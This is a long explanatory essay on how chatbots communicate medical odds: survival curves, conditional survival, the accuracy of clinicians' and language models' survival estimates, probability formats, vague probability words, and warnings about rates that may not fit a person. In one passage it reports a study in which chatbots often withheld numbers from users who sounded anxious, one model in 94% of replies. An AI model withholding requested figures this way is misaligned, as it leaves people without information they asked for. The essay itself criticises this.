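Some readers take the essay as permission to ignore bad odds. The Health Care Blog's *Hope, Statistics and the Overtreatment of Cancer* (2016) objects that Gould could only hope to be an exception, not choose to be one. It suggests that for every optimist who lives 20 years with mesothelioma, there may be ten who live two months. Those ten don't write essays, so famous survivors are a biased sample. The article argues that hope of being an exception is the main reason patients receive costly, unhelpful treatment at the end of life.

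The surgeon Atul Gawande made a similar argument in *The New Yorker* in 2010. In a passage quoted by Borkowski (2010), he sees nothing wrong with looking for the long tail of survivors unless it leaves people unprepared for the far more likely outcome. He compares much of American medicine to a system for "dispensing the medical equivalent of lottery tickets".

Gould had specific grounds for expecting to outlive the median, so his reasoning holds up better than the lesson some readers draw from it. But outliving the median is much more likely than living far into the tail. If the death rate stays constant, only one in eight of the patients who outlive an eight-month median will reach 32 months. A chatbot that tells someone "half of patients live longer than eight months" should therefore add how many live for two years and for five.

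### Reading a survival curve

A survival curve shows the share of a group still alive at each point after diagnosis or the start of treatment. The median is the time at which the curve falls to 50%, and the five-year survival rate is its height at five years. Many studies end while some patients are still alive, so the right-hand end of the curve may depend on only a few people.

The curve also shows how the odds change for someone who has already survived for a while. If S(t) is the share alive after t years, the chance that a person alive after one year will reach five is:

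S(5) / S(1)

Suppose 60% of patients live at least one year after diagnosis and 20% live at least five. Of 100 patients, 60 are alive after a year and 20 of those 60 reach five years, so a patient who has survived one year has a 33% chance of reaching five. This figure, called conditional survival, is her chance of living four more years. A chatbot would need the six-year survival rate to work out her chance of living five more.

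*Estimating scenarios for survival time in patients with advanced melanoma* (Smith-Uffen, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports survival for two groups of trial patients whose first treatment was a combination of targeted drugs. The average survival rate was 74% at one year, 51% at two and 33% at five. A patient who had survived one year therefore had a 45% chance of reaching five, and a patient who had survived two had a 65% chance.

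The chance rises partly because less of the five years remains and partly because the death rate can fall. In the example, 60% of patients survive the first year and 20% survive all five. If 60% of the remaining patients survived each later year, 8% would reach five years. For 20% to reach five years, about 76% of the remaining patients must survive each later year, perhaps because those with the most aggressive cancers have already died.

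Conditional survival is still an average, so a woman whose cancer has started growing again after a year probably has a lower chance than 33%, and one with no sign of disease probably has a higher one. A chatbot should therefore ask when doctors diagnosed the cancer and what has happened since, or it may quote a newly diagnosed patient's odds to someone who has lived through the most dangerous period.

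### Older patients' treatments

A five-year survival rate published in 2026 and based on patients followed for the full five years describes people diagnosed in 2021 or earlier. Many of them started treatment before the newest drugs were available.

*Trends in Immunotherapy (IO) Use and Survival* shows how much this can matter. It covers 1.3 million Americans with stage IV cancer, which has spread to distant parts of the body.

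| Cancer | Median survival, diagnosed 2004–2010 | Median survival, diagnosed 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 7.1 months | 14.9 months |
| Kidney | 8.0 months | 13.5 months |
| Pancreatic | 3.6 months | 4.2 months |
| Bladder | 7.4 months | 7.4 months |

A melanoma patient diagnosed in 2018 who relied on the older figure would have expected less than half the median survival of her own group. But the bladder figures show that a chatbot can't just raise every old rate. It should give the years of diagnosis each rate covers and check whether treatment for that cancer has changed since. The patient organisation Living Beyond Breast Cancer warns that its five-year rates for 2015–2021 don't reflect several newer medicines.

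### How accurately doctors predict survival

Doctors who know the patient also find it hard to predict how long they will live. Researchers often count a prediction as accurate if it is off by no more than a third of the actual survival time. By that standard, Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont found that 20% of predictions for 468 terminally ill patients were accurate and 63% were too long. *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* summarises a Japanese study of 2,036 patients, in which 35% of predictions were accurate and 45% were too long.

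But doctors aren't always too optimistic. In *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, eight oncologists predicted survival for 200 outpatients. About a third of the predictions were accurate, 44% were too short and 23% were too long. The oncologists' confidence in a prediction was not significantly related to its accuracy. A chatbot therefore has no good reason to assume that a doctor's estimate is too long, or that a confident one is right.

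White, Reid and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care*, examined 42 studies and found that no type of clinician was consistently more accurate than the others. Clinicians tended to do better in the four studies in which they estimated the probability of surviving to a given date, with c-statistics of 0.74 to 0.78. The c-statistic measures how well they ranked patients, so it can't be compared directly with the share of accurate predictions.

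Even death within a week is hard to predict. In *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, a study of 1,833 patients with advanced cancer, doctors were right in 77% of the cases where they predicted death within a week, but they predicted only 37% of the deaths that occurred in that time.

Oncologists gave more useful answers when asked for a spread of survival times. Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005), in *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, asked oncologists in Sydney to imagine a group of patients similar to each of 102 people with incurable cancer and estimate how long 90%, 50% and 10% of that group would live. Only 29% of their median estimates were within a third of the patient's actual survival time, but exactly half the patients lived at least as long as the estimated median. One in ten died before the time the oncologists expected 90% to reach, and 17% outlived the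 time they expected only 10% to reach.

So the oncologists were well calibrated even though most of their individual survival estimates were far off. They had recorded estimates for only half of the eligible patients, probably those with a clearer prognosis, so their accuracy across all patients may have been lower.

### Best, typical and worst cases

Stockler and colleagues suggested turning the median into a range. Survival in their group closely followed a curve in which the death rate stays constant, so that the number of patients alive halves with each median that passes:

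S(t) = 2^(−t/m)

Here m is the median survival time. On this curve, 71% of patients are alive at half the median and 25% at twice the median, so 46% die between those times. One in ten dies before about 0.15 times the median, and one in ten lives beyond 3.3 times the median.

Survival in real groups doesn't follow the curve exactly, especially in the tail. With an eight-month median, the curve would give a patient about a one-in-a-billion chance of living 20 years, as Gould did. Later work therefore tested simple multiples against actual survival curves. *How long have I got?* (2011) used 36 trials with 13,083 women who were starting chemotherapy for breast cancer that had spread. It counted an estimate as accurate if it was between 0.75 and 1.33 times the true value.

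| Point in the range | Multiple of the median | If the median is 12 months | Share of curves where the estimate was accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten has died | a quarter | 3 months | 73% |
| One in four has died | half | 6 months | 97% |
| One in four is still alive | double | 24 months | 95% |
| One in ten is still alive | triple | 36 months | 96% |

Doubling and tripling the median somewhat overestimated survival. The average median was 21.7 months, which gives 43 months when doubled and 65 when tripled, but the actual averages at those points were 36 and 56 months.

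Nahm, Stockler and colleagues (2022), in *Using three scenarios to explain life expectancy in advanced cancer*, tried the method with 222 patients who had said they wanted figures. Each oncologist estimated the median survival of similar patients, and a web tool used that estimate to calculate worst-case, most likely and best-case ranges. Again, only 27% of the single estimates were within a third of the patient's actual survival. But 51% of patients died within the most likely range, which ran from half to double the estimate. Another 7% died within the worst-case range, and 13% lived into the best-case range.

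Those shares add up to only 71% because the three ranges have gaps between them. With a 12-month median, someone who lives 4 or 30 months fits none of the scenarios. A chatbot could avoid these gaps by giving the four points in the table instead, for example "one in four people in this group dies within 6 months, and one in four lives longer than 24 months".

Of the patients who answered the questionnaire, 91% found the three scenarios helpful and 41% found them upsetting, which means many found them both helpful and upsetting. These results don't show how people who hadn't asked for figures would react.

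The accuracy of the multiples also depends on the treatment. Smith-Uffen and colleagues found that they were badly wrong for immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack the cancer. Among melanoma patients whose first treatment was a combination of immunotherapy drugs, the median survival was 73 months in the only trial group followed long enough to reach it. By these multiples, one patient in ten would die within about 18 months (a quarter of the median) and one in four within about 37 months (half the median). But across the five such groups, one in ten had died by about 4 months and one in four by about 13 months.

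For these patients, Smith-Uffen and colleagues recommend giving the shares alive after one year (77%), two years (64%) and five years (51%). The five-year figure comes from a single group. If a chatbot can find a survival curve for the right treatment, it should read the range from that curve. It should use the multiples only when it can find just a median.

### A language model's survival estimates

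*Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models estimate survival from a description of the patient. The test patients came from two American cohorts, with about 5,000 from MSK-CHORD, a public research dataset, and 18,200 from the private records of the Providence hospital network. Both cohorts included people with lung, breast, colorectal, pancreatic or prostate cancer.

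The team turned each patient's record into a short description that included facts such as age, stage, earlier treatment and gene mutations. They asked GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, for the probability that the patient would be alive at each half-year point from 0 to 10 years, and calculated an expected survival time from these probabilities. For comparison, they trained a random survival forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, for each cancer in each cohort. The forests learned from other patients in the same cohort, while GPT-5.6-Sol received no such examples.

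The table gives three of the ten comparisons. The average error is the typical distance between the predicted and actual survival times. The c-index is the discrimination measure, here based on how often the model predicted worse survival for whichever of two patients died first.

| Cancer and cohort | Average error, GPT-5.6-Sol | Average error, forest | c-index, GPT-5.6-Sol | c-index, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
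| Lung, MSK-CHORD | 2.35 years | 2.16 years | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Lung, Providence | 4.70 years | 4.32 years | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Prostate, MSK-CHORD | 5.52 years | 6.58 years | 0.75 | 0.82 |

GPT-5.6-Sol's average error was also close to the forest's for pancreatic cancer at Providence (2.93 years against 2.77), but clearly larger for colorectal cancer there (7.71 against 6.54). The model ranked patients less well than the forest for every cancer in both cohorts.

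An error close to the forest's can still be large. Recorded survival among the MSK-CHORD lung patients averaged 2.5 years, counting those still alive only up to their last contact, so an error of 2.35 years is nearly as long as that average. About half of these lung patients, and two thirds of the prostate patients, were still alive when the data ended. The team had to estimate how long they would live, so for them the error measures the gap between two estimates. This makes GPT-5.6-Sol's apparent advantage on prostate cancer weaker evidence.

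The model's average survival curves were close to the actual ones for the first three years in MSK-CHORD and the first five at Providence, but tended to be too low after that. The ten-year limit in the prompt lowered the expected survival times, but it doesn't explain why the probabilities were too low within those ten years. Outdated survival figures in the training text might explain this, although the study didn't test it. A patient who has already done well for several years therefore has reason to doubt a pessimistic long-term estimate.

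The team also tested whether deaths happened as often as each set of curves implied. If the curves are well calibrated, for instance, about one patient in ten should die while their curve still gives them at least a 90% chance of being alive. GPT-5.6-Sol failed this test for all five cancers in both cohorts. The forests passed for all five in MSK-CHORD but only for pancreatic cancer at Providence. The paper's discussion describes GPT-5.6-Sol as well calibrated for two cancers at Providence, but the test results contradict this.

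### The right average in the wrong order

A model that predicts only a group's average can't distinguish between its members, and the average error doesn't reveal this weakness. Suppose half of a group live for 2 years and the other half for 6. One model predicts 4 years for everyone, so each prediction is off by 2 years. Another predicts 4 years for those who live 2, and 8 for those who live 6. Its predictions are also off by 2 years each, but they rank the two halves correctly, so only this model could help a patient learn whether she is likely to do better than most.

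GPT-5.6-Sol was between these extremes. For the MSK-CHORD lung patients, it scored a c-index of 0.70 when given only information about the stage and progression of the cancer, and only 0.72 when given all the facts. The forest also scored 0.70 with the same limited information but reached 0.76 with everything, apparently because it learned more from the remaining facts. At Providence the two models gained more similar amounts, so this explains only part of the difference.

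A patient would probably give a chatbot less information than the MSK-CHORD descriptions contained. Those included results for 23 genes, which few people would type in. With less information, GPT-5.6-Sol's answer is best treated as a rough survival curve for people with a similar cancer.

Language models may be more useful for finding the facts that a trained survival model needs. In *Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients*, Kiermeyer, Lenfers and colleagues (2026) used Meta's Llama 4 Scout to extract details such as other illnesses, pain and difficulty moving from the medical notes of 2,708 lung cancer patients and 814 colon cancer patients at a German hospital. They then trained random survival forests on these details along with stage, age and sex. The c-index rose from 0.64 with stage alone to 0.72 for lung cancer, and from 0.59 to 0.70 for colon cancer.

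The training also showed which of Llama's judgements to trust. In both cancers, patients whom Llama judged to have difficulty moving tended to die sooner. But lung patients whom it labelled "high-risk" lived longer than others once the analysis accounted for stage and the other facts, so the label alone would have misled them.

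## Putting the odds into numbers and words

A reader can misunderstand a probability even when a chatbot gives the right figure. In 2005, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues reported what pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York thought "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant. To a meteorologist, it means that rain falls on 3 of every 10 days with conditions like tomorrow's. New York was the only city where most people gave that answer. In the four European cities, people preferred the explanation that it would rain 30% of the time, followed by the explanation that it would rain in 30% of the area. Both interpretations wrongly imply that it is certain to rain.

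### Thirty per cent of what

Gigerenzer also describes a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, gave them a 30 to 50% chance of a sexual problem. Many of them thought something would go wrong in 30 to 50% of their own sexual encounters. When the psychiatrist began saying that 3 to 5 of every 10 patients have such a problem, patients seemed less anxious about the drug. This is one doctor's experience, not a controlled study, but the patients who misunderstood made the same kind of mistake as the pedestrians. They applied a rate for a group of patients to their own sexual encounters.

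When a chatbot gives a probability, it should always name the reference class, the group of people the number describes. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a primer for people who write decision aids for patients, criticises the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it leaves this out. Its preferred wording is "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes".

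That version also gives a time span, and the length of the span can change the figure a great deal. If 1% of a group have a stroke each year and the rate stays constant, about 26% will have had one after 30 years (1 − 0.99³⁰). A reader who sees only "1%" can't tell whether it covers a year or a lifetime.

### Counts and percentages

A natural frequency expresses a probability as a count of people, as in "25 of every 100 women". Natural frequencies help most when someone has to combine several probabilities. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Few people can work out from these percentages how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease, but counts make it easier. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 without the disease, 99 also test positive. So 9 of the 108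 people who test positive, or about 8%, have the disease.

In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students solved 7% of Bayesian problems correctly when given probabilities and 45% when given natural frequencies, which are counts of people or cases. Other experiments found smaller gains or none. *Evidencing How Experience and Problem Format Affect Probabilistic Reasoning Through Interaction Analysis* reports that counts raised the share of correct answers from 14% to 39% when the figures matched what participants had experienced, but only from 2% to 9% when they didn't. With either format, people who answered correctly tended to be better with numbers. In *Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior?*, about 14.5% of participants answered correctly with either format. The question was vaguely worded ("what is the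 likelihood"), and some people answered "not likely", so the wording may have hidden a benefit.

Counts seem to have little advantage over percentages for a single probability. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) found in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* that people perceive 10% and 10 in 100 as about equally large. They reserve the term "natural frequency" for linked counts like those in the test example. Studies have produced conflicting results on which format people remember better. The main reason to write "25 of every 100 women aged 38" is that the writer has to say who the 100 are.

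### One denominator

In 16 of the 22 findings that Ancker and colleagues reviewed, people perceived a chance as larger, or worried about it more, when it was written in the form "1 in 10" rather than as 10% or 10 in 100. The "1 in X" form also makes chances harder to compare, because 1 in 25 is a bigger chance than 1 in 40 although 25 is the smaller number. The companion review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), found that people calculate better when the denominators match. A chatbot comparing 4 in 100 with 3 in 1,000 should therefore write 40 in 1,000 and 3 in 1,000. It should also round, because people remember whole numbers better than decimals.

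A famous result about how denominators affect perceived risk has turned out to be less dependable. In 1997 Kimihiko Yamagishi reported that people rated a cancer as riskier if it killed 1,286 of 10,000 people than if it killed 24.14 of 100, even though the second rate is nearly twice the first. But of five other findings on changing the denominator, only one showed any difference in how large the chance seemed. Keeping the denominator fixed is still sensible because it also makes the arithmetic easier.

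### Comparing two chances

Suppose 30% of patients on one drug have a complication, compared with 15% on another. "Half the risk" and "15 fewer in every 100" both correctly describe the second drug. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, found strong evidence that relative figures such as "half the risk" make a treatment seem more effective, and moderate to strong evidence that they make people more inclined to act. *Medicines and society* (2025) notes that patients are often less likely to accept preventive medicines when the benefit is given in absolute terms. Because the same relative reduction can mean a large or a small benefit, the chatbot should give both absolute risks first and include the relative risk only alongside them.

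The way absolute figures are presented can also affect how much a reader worries. In two findings, people worried less about a side effect presented as "3 more people in 100, on top of 10" than as 13 in 100 compared with 10 in 100. The first version shows how much of the risk comes from the drug, so the lower level of worry may be more appropriate for someone deciding whether to take it.

Framing means choosing whether to state the chance that something happens or the chance that it doesn't. In all 11 findings on good outcomes that Ancker and colleagues reviewed, people thought success was more likely when they read the success rate than when they read the failure rate. In four of eight findings on bad outcomes, the outcome seemed more likely when people read the chance of it happening than when they read the chance of it not happening. The other four showed no effect. Framing also strongly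 affected which of several risky options people chose. A chatbot can give both sides, as in "25 of 100 women had a baby and 75 didn't". There is weak evidence that order matters too. In one experiment, people worried more about side effects if they had read about the benefits first.

### Grids of 100 figures

An icon array is a grid, often of 100 small figures, in which colour marks the people who have the outcome. Readers can see at once how many people have the outcome and how many don't. In *Too Worried to Judge*, participants found data about breast cancer easier to understand from icons than from written frequencies (mean difficulty ratings of 3.0 and 4.1), and the result for high blood pressure was similar. The effect was medium-sized.

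The grid must include the people who don't have the outcome, because four coloured figures on their own make a 4% risk seem larger than four among 96 white ones. But adding a full grid to a written count almost never changed how large or worrying people found the risk. A chatbot doesn't need to draw a grid for every answer, though it could offer one to a reader who finds the numbers difficult.

*Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) checked 35 recommendations for patient decision aids against 1,119 findings from 316 papers. It found strong support for using full grids and fixed denominators, and for avoiding probability words, the "1 in X" form and relative risks that could exaggerate an effect. Support was weaker for adding comparisons or labels such as "high". These reviews all come from the same project, so their agreement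 isn't independent confirmation. Much of the research measured immediate impressions, which may not predict what people later decide.

### What "rare" and "common" mean to people

Readers disagree widely about what words like "rare" and "common" mean, but writers often choose them because they think numbers will confuse people. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies and found that individuals took "rare" to mean anything from 0 to 80% and "common" anything from 10 to 100%, so one reader can take "rare" to mean a higher probability than another takes "common" to mean.

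The European Commission has defined probability words for drug labels, but the public doesn't use its definitions. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) compare the official meanings with those used by the public and by four chatbots: ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Word | Official meaning on drug labels | Average public estimate | Average of the four chatbots |
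|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10% | 4% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 18% | 12% |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 59% | 36% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60% | 65% |

A patient who reads that a side effect is "common" may expect it to affect most people, when the label could mean 2 in 100. In two studies with 1,053 participants in total, about 70% of estimates fell outside the official range. "Rare" has another official meaning when it describes a disease. According to Vanderbilt Health's *AI gets risk wrong in the clinic* (2026), a rare disease in the United States affects fewer than 200,000 Americans at any one time, or fewer than about 1 in 1,650.

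Words outside the official scale are not much more reliable. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) reports that people disagree most about phrases for chances between 20% and 80%, the range that contains many of the odds people ask about. Readings of opposite phrases also don't add up to 100%, and the averages for one Dutch pair totaled 90%. More numerate people agree somewhat better with official definitions, but the correlation between numeracy and agreement was only 0.25 in *Verbal probabilities*, which used guidelines for intelligence reports.

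In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who read risks described only in words gave higher and less accurate estimates than people who read words with numbers. The effect on their estimates was very large (a partial eta squared of 0.36, where 0.14 counts as large), and it was strongest for low risks. With words alone, people were also less accurate about risks tailored to the patient than about generic ones. This is a particular problem for a chatbot, because its answers are supposed to be personal.

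### What the words mean to models

Language models have learned words for probability from people, and they mostly put them in the right order. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions into numbers and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models gave higher numbers than people for both positive and negative words, though not for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at 37%. The figure for people averages some who take "possible" to mean close to zero and others who take it to mean close to 50%. If a model writes "pregnancy is possible" to mean an even chance, some readers may feel hopeful, while others may despair because they think the chance is close to zero.

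The four chatbots that Jackson and colleagues tested mostly gave the official drug-label words meanings between the public's and the official ones. Their average for "rare" was less than half the public's but more than 40 times the official maximum. Their estimates also differed from one another. For "common", Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 17% and Gemini 2.0's was 66%. All four chatbots are much less advanced than the models of late 2026.

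Choosing a word for a known number is a separate task. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on it. Each model was given the output of a simulated forecasting program: 100 probabilities, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, scattered around a central value. The model had to pick one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. The test covered six settings, including floods, cancer and restaurant recommendations.

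Most models usually chose the same words when they saw the same data again, but many didn't reliably choose stronger words for higher probabilities. The paper calls this calibration, although it measures whether the words are in the right order, not whether they match how often events happen. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood and the other models scored between 0.18 and 0.78. For certainty, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models kept choosing moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". Giving them the central value and a measure of certainty directly didn't improve the scores, so they seem to have trouble with choosing the words rather than with the statistics.

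The certainty result may look worse than it is. Even the least certain forecasts in the test had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so a person might also have called all of them "somewhat certain". Models also scored lower if they left some phrases unused, and GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 under another measure of spread. Most of the nine models were small. The simplest remedy is for a chatbot to give a range, such as "between 20 and 30 of every 100", without an adjective for certainty.

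Models may also avoid the middle of the scale when they give numbers. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked eight reasoning models and groups of people how likely one everyday event was to follow from another, such as crops dying after a drought. People often gave middling answers, but the models rarely did. The study had no correct answers to compare with, so it doesn't prove the models were wrong, but it is another reason to take a figure such as 25% or 60% from a table when one exists.

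### Whether the person wants a number

Most people seem to want numbers. In 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, majorities of 54% to 95% preferred numbers, alone or with words. But the share who prefer words can be large, especially when the subject is frightening. Among 210 cancer outpatients, 38% wanted both, 28% wanted only words, 16% wanted only numbers, and the rest had no preference. In a sample of mothers asked about newborn care, 53% preferred words.

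Jackson and colleagues found that chatbots were less likely to give numbers to people who sounded worried. Their simulated patients asked what a word such as "rare" meant, so the study doesn't show whether the models would also have left out a survival rate. The odds that a model gave no number were 3.25 times as high when the condition was severe, and 4.63 times as high when the question sounded anxious. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no number in reply to 43% of the anxious questions and about 19% of the calm ones. ChatGPT-4o gave no number in reply to 94% of all questions. The models could give numbers when their instructions required it.

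Withholding a figure can be kind, but an anxious tone is weak evidence that someone doesn't want one. Doctors have the better method of asking. In SPIKES, a six-step protocol for giving bad news that Walter Baile, Robert Buckman and colleagues published in 2000, the doctor finds out how much the patient wants to know before explaining anything. The trial of best, typical and worst cases for cancer survival likewise included only patients who had said they wanted figures.

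A chatbot can ask in one sentence whether someone wants numbers: "I can give you survival figures, or talk about what usually happens without numbers. Which would you prefer?" This is useful when someone who has just received a diagnosis types "is this serious?", because they haven't indicated which they want. Someone who types "what are my chances of a baby at 38?" has already asked for numbers, so the question would only delay the reply.

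### Rewriting a reply

Suppose a chatbot gives the 38-year-old woman this answer: "Success is less common at 38, but it's certainly possible. Your chance is about 23%, and continuing treatment raises it by half." The figures come from the CDC's data, but she can't tell what the 23% is a share of or what "by half" adds to. A better reply would be:

> "In the United States, 23 of every 100 egg retrievals planned in 2020 by women aged 38 to 40, using their own eggs, led to a baby, and 77 didn't. The 23 include births from embryo transfers begun within the following 12 months. Of every 100 women that age who were new to IVF, 35 had a baby and 65 didn't, after an average of 1.4 planned retrievals each. Your own chances may be higher or lower. I can show either figure as a grid of 100."

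The new reply leaves out "raises it by half". The first chatbot got that claim by dividing 35 by 23, but one figure is based on retrievals and the other on women, so the ratio doesn't show how much another attempt would improve her chances.

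## Saying how the rate may not fit

The improved reply to the 38-year-old woman still contains the sentence "Your own chances may be higher or lower." That is true of anyone, so it gives her no reason to raise or lower her estimate. It would be more useful to give a reason the quoted base rate may not apply to her and say whether the rate is likely to be too high or too low.

### What "everyone is different" can mean

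People who say "everyone is different" may mean that the rate is uncertain, that this person may differ from the group, or that nobody can predict the outcome. Suppose the 25% rate for women aged 38 came from a study of 400 women.

| What the chatbot means | What it could tell her | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is uncertain | "The 25% comes from 400 women, so the rate for women like them is probably between 21% and 29%." | data on more women |
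| She may differ from the group | "Few of those women had already had two failed cycles, so your chance is probably below 25%." | the rate among women with the same history |
| The outcome is open | "Even if 25% is exactly right for women like you, nobody can tell whether you'll be one of the 25 in 100 who have a baby." | only the treatment itself |

Confusing these meanings can lead to bad decisions. A woman who hears "nobody can tell" may conclude that the rate is unreliable and ignore it. She may also take a narrow range as a sign that the figure fits her. With 40,000 women in the study, the range would shrink to between 24.6% and 25.4%, but the figure still wouldn't reflect her failed cycles.

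Even medical risk calculators often give no range. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) compares two calculators for people with brain injuries. For one 54-year-old, the CRASH calculator gives a 59% chance of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 48% to 69%. IMPACT gives only a single figure. Riley and colleagues want developers to work out the uncertainty of every model's predictions, but they don't think doctors should automatically pass it on to patients. A member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, told them about a consultant who had quoted a 70% chance of survival. The member now wondered how reliable that figure could have been, but accepted that some families would rather not know.

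The CRASH interval reflects only sampling uncertainty. A warning that the rate may not fit has to cover differences between hospitals and in definitions, which Barreñada and colleagues call applicability uncertainty.

### What a useful warning contains

To give a good warning that a rate may not fit someone, a model first describes the group behind the rate, including its place and years. The model then names the fact that may set the person apart, says whether that fact raises or lowers the chance and by roughly how much, and ends with what would settle the question.

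The size of the push is the hardest part, but a published table sometimes allows a rough estimate. If the CDC's birth rate per intended egg retrieval falls steadily from 36.3% in the middle of the 35–37 age band to 23.3% in the middle of the 38–40 band, the figure at 38 is:

36.3 − 2/3 × (36.3 − 23.3) = 27.6%

The chatbot can now tell the woman that her age alone suggests about 28%, not 23%. The table compares this answer with two weaker ones.

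| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| Bare figure | "Your chance is 23%." |
| Blanket hedge | "About 23% of women your age succeed, but everyone is different, so your chances may be higher or lower. Please talk to your doctor." |
| Specific warning | "In the United States, 23 of every 100 egg retrievals planned in 2020 by women aged 38 to 40 led to a baby. You're at the younger end of that group, so your age alone suggests about 28. A low egg count would pull that down. If you've had the test, your clinic can tell you how often women your age with your result have a baby there." |

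The blanket hedge makes the bare figure sound less certain, but the woman can't tell whether to think of 10% or 50%. The specific warning changes her estimate and gives her a question to ask at her next appointment.

Saying how the rate may not fit also takes longer, so a chatbot should mention only the one or two facts that could change the person's chance most. It can choose them the same way it chooses which questions to ask.

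### When to warn

Five situations call for a misfit warning. The examples use cases and figures from earlier sections.

| Trigger | What the chatbot could say |
|---|---|
| A missing fact | "I don't know your egg count. A low count would put you below this figure, and a normal one would put you slightly above it." |
| Another country or period | "This median comes from Americans whose advanced melanoma was diagnosed between 2004 and 2010. Those diagnosed in 2016–2019 typically lived about twice as long, so it's probably too short for you." |
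| Selected cases | "This table covers people who bought annuities, and they tend to be healthier than average. With your heart failure, your chance of reaching 95 is probably lower." |
| A rare combination | "I found one rate for Black patients and another for patients with female partners, but none for women in both groups. Yours could even lie outside the range between them." |
| A differently defined outcome | "This is the pregnancy rate. About 18 in 100 of those pregnancies don't end in a live birth, so your chance of a baby is nearly a fifth lower." |

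Rare combinations of characteristics are the hardest to handle, because the chatbot often can't tell whether the rate is too high or too low for the person. Riley and colleagues point out that a model's estimates are less certain for people whose mix of characteristics was uncommon in the data. When the chatbot can't tell, it should give a wider range and say that the rate could be wrong in either direction.

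When none of the five applies, the chatbot can give the rate and name the group it describes without adding a warning. If every answer carries a warning, the user can't use the warnings to tell a doubtful rate from a sound one.

### Five cautions for a judge

In 2016, in the case of Eric Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ordered written warnings of this kind for judges. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates offenders from 1 to 10 by comparing them with people who have similar records. Loomis scored high on all three scales, and the judge cited the scores as one reason for refusing probation.

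Loomis argued, among other things, that the judge had sentenced him on data about a group rather than on his own character and conduct. The court disagreed in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (FindLaw). It held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score alongside other factors, but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required any sentencing report that includes a score to carry five cautions.

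| Caution | Which way might the score be wrong? |
|---|---|
| The company has kept secret how the program weighs the facts. | not stated |
| The scores come from group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual. | not stated |
| Some studies have questioned whether the program rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. | too high for minority offenders |
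| The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet checked it on people in Wisconsin. | not stated |
| The program was meant for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing. | not stated |

The caution about group data is correct, but it applies to every score the program produces, so it gives a judge no more reason to doubt Loomis's score than anyone else's. The caution about Wisconsin is better because it names a place and a study that could settle the question. Only the caution about minority offenders suggests whether a score might be too high or too low.

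The opinion also supports a more specific warning. It quotes the state's corrections department as explaining that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a record of failing supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he or she has never committed a violent offence. A judge can check whether that describes the defendant. But the opinion doesn't report how often such people go on to commit violence, so the judge can't tell from it whether the score is too high.

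The court expected the list to change. If researchers tested the program in Wisconsin, for example, the report should drop that caution or give the results. A chatbot's warnings need updating too, since "nobody has studied this in your country" may no longer be true a year later.

### Whether warnings change decisions

*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the Loomis warnings on 878 Americans who had served on juries or had similar experience. The participants considered fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings affected their estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions, and did not make them better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. Putting the warnings in plainer language or adding that the program's accuracy was low made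 essentially no difference.

People followed the program's advice less when Engel and Grgić-Hlača combined strong graphic warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers. Unfortunately, this happened mostly where the advice was closer to the truth. A general warning can make people trust a score less without helping them see which scores are wrong, so they may discard good advice along with bad. The participants were lay people deciding about bail, and trained judges might respond differently. The experiment also doesn't show what a warning about one particular defendant would have done.

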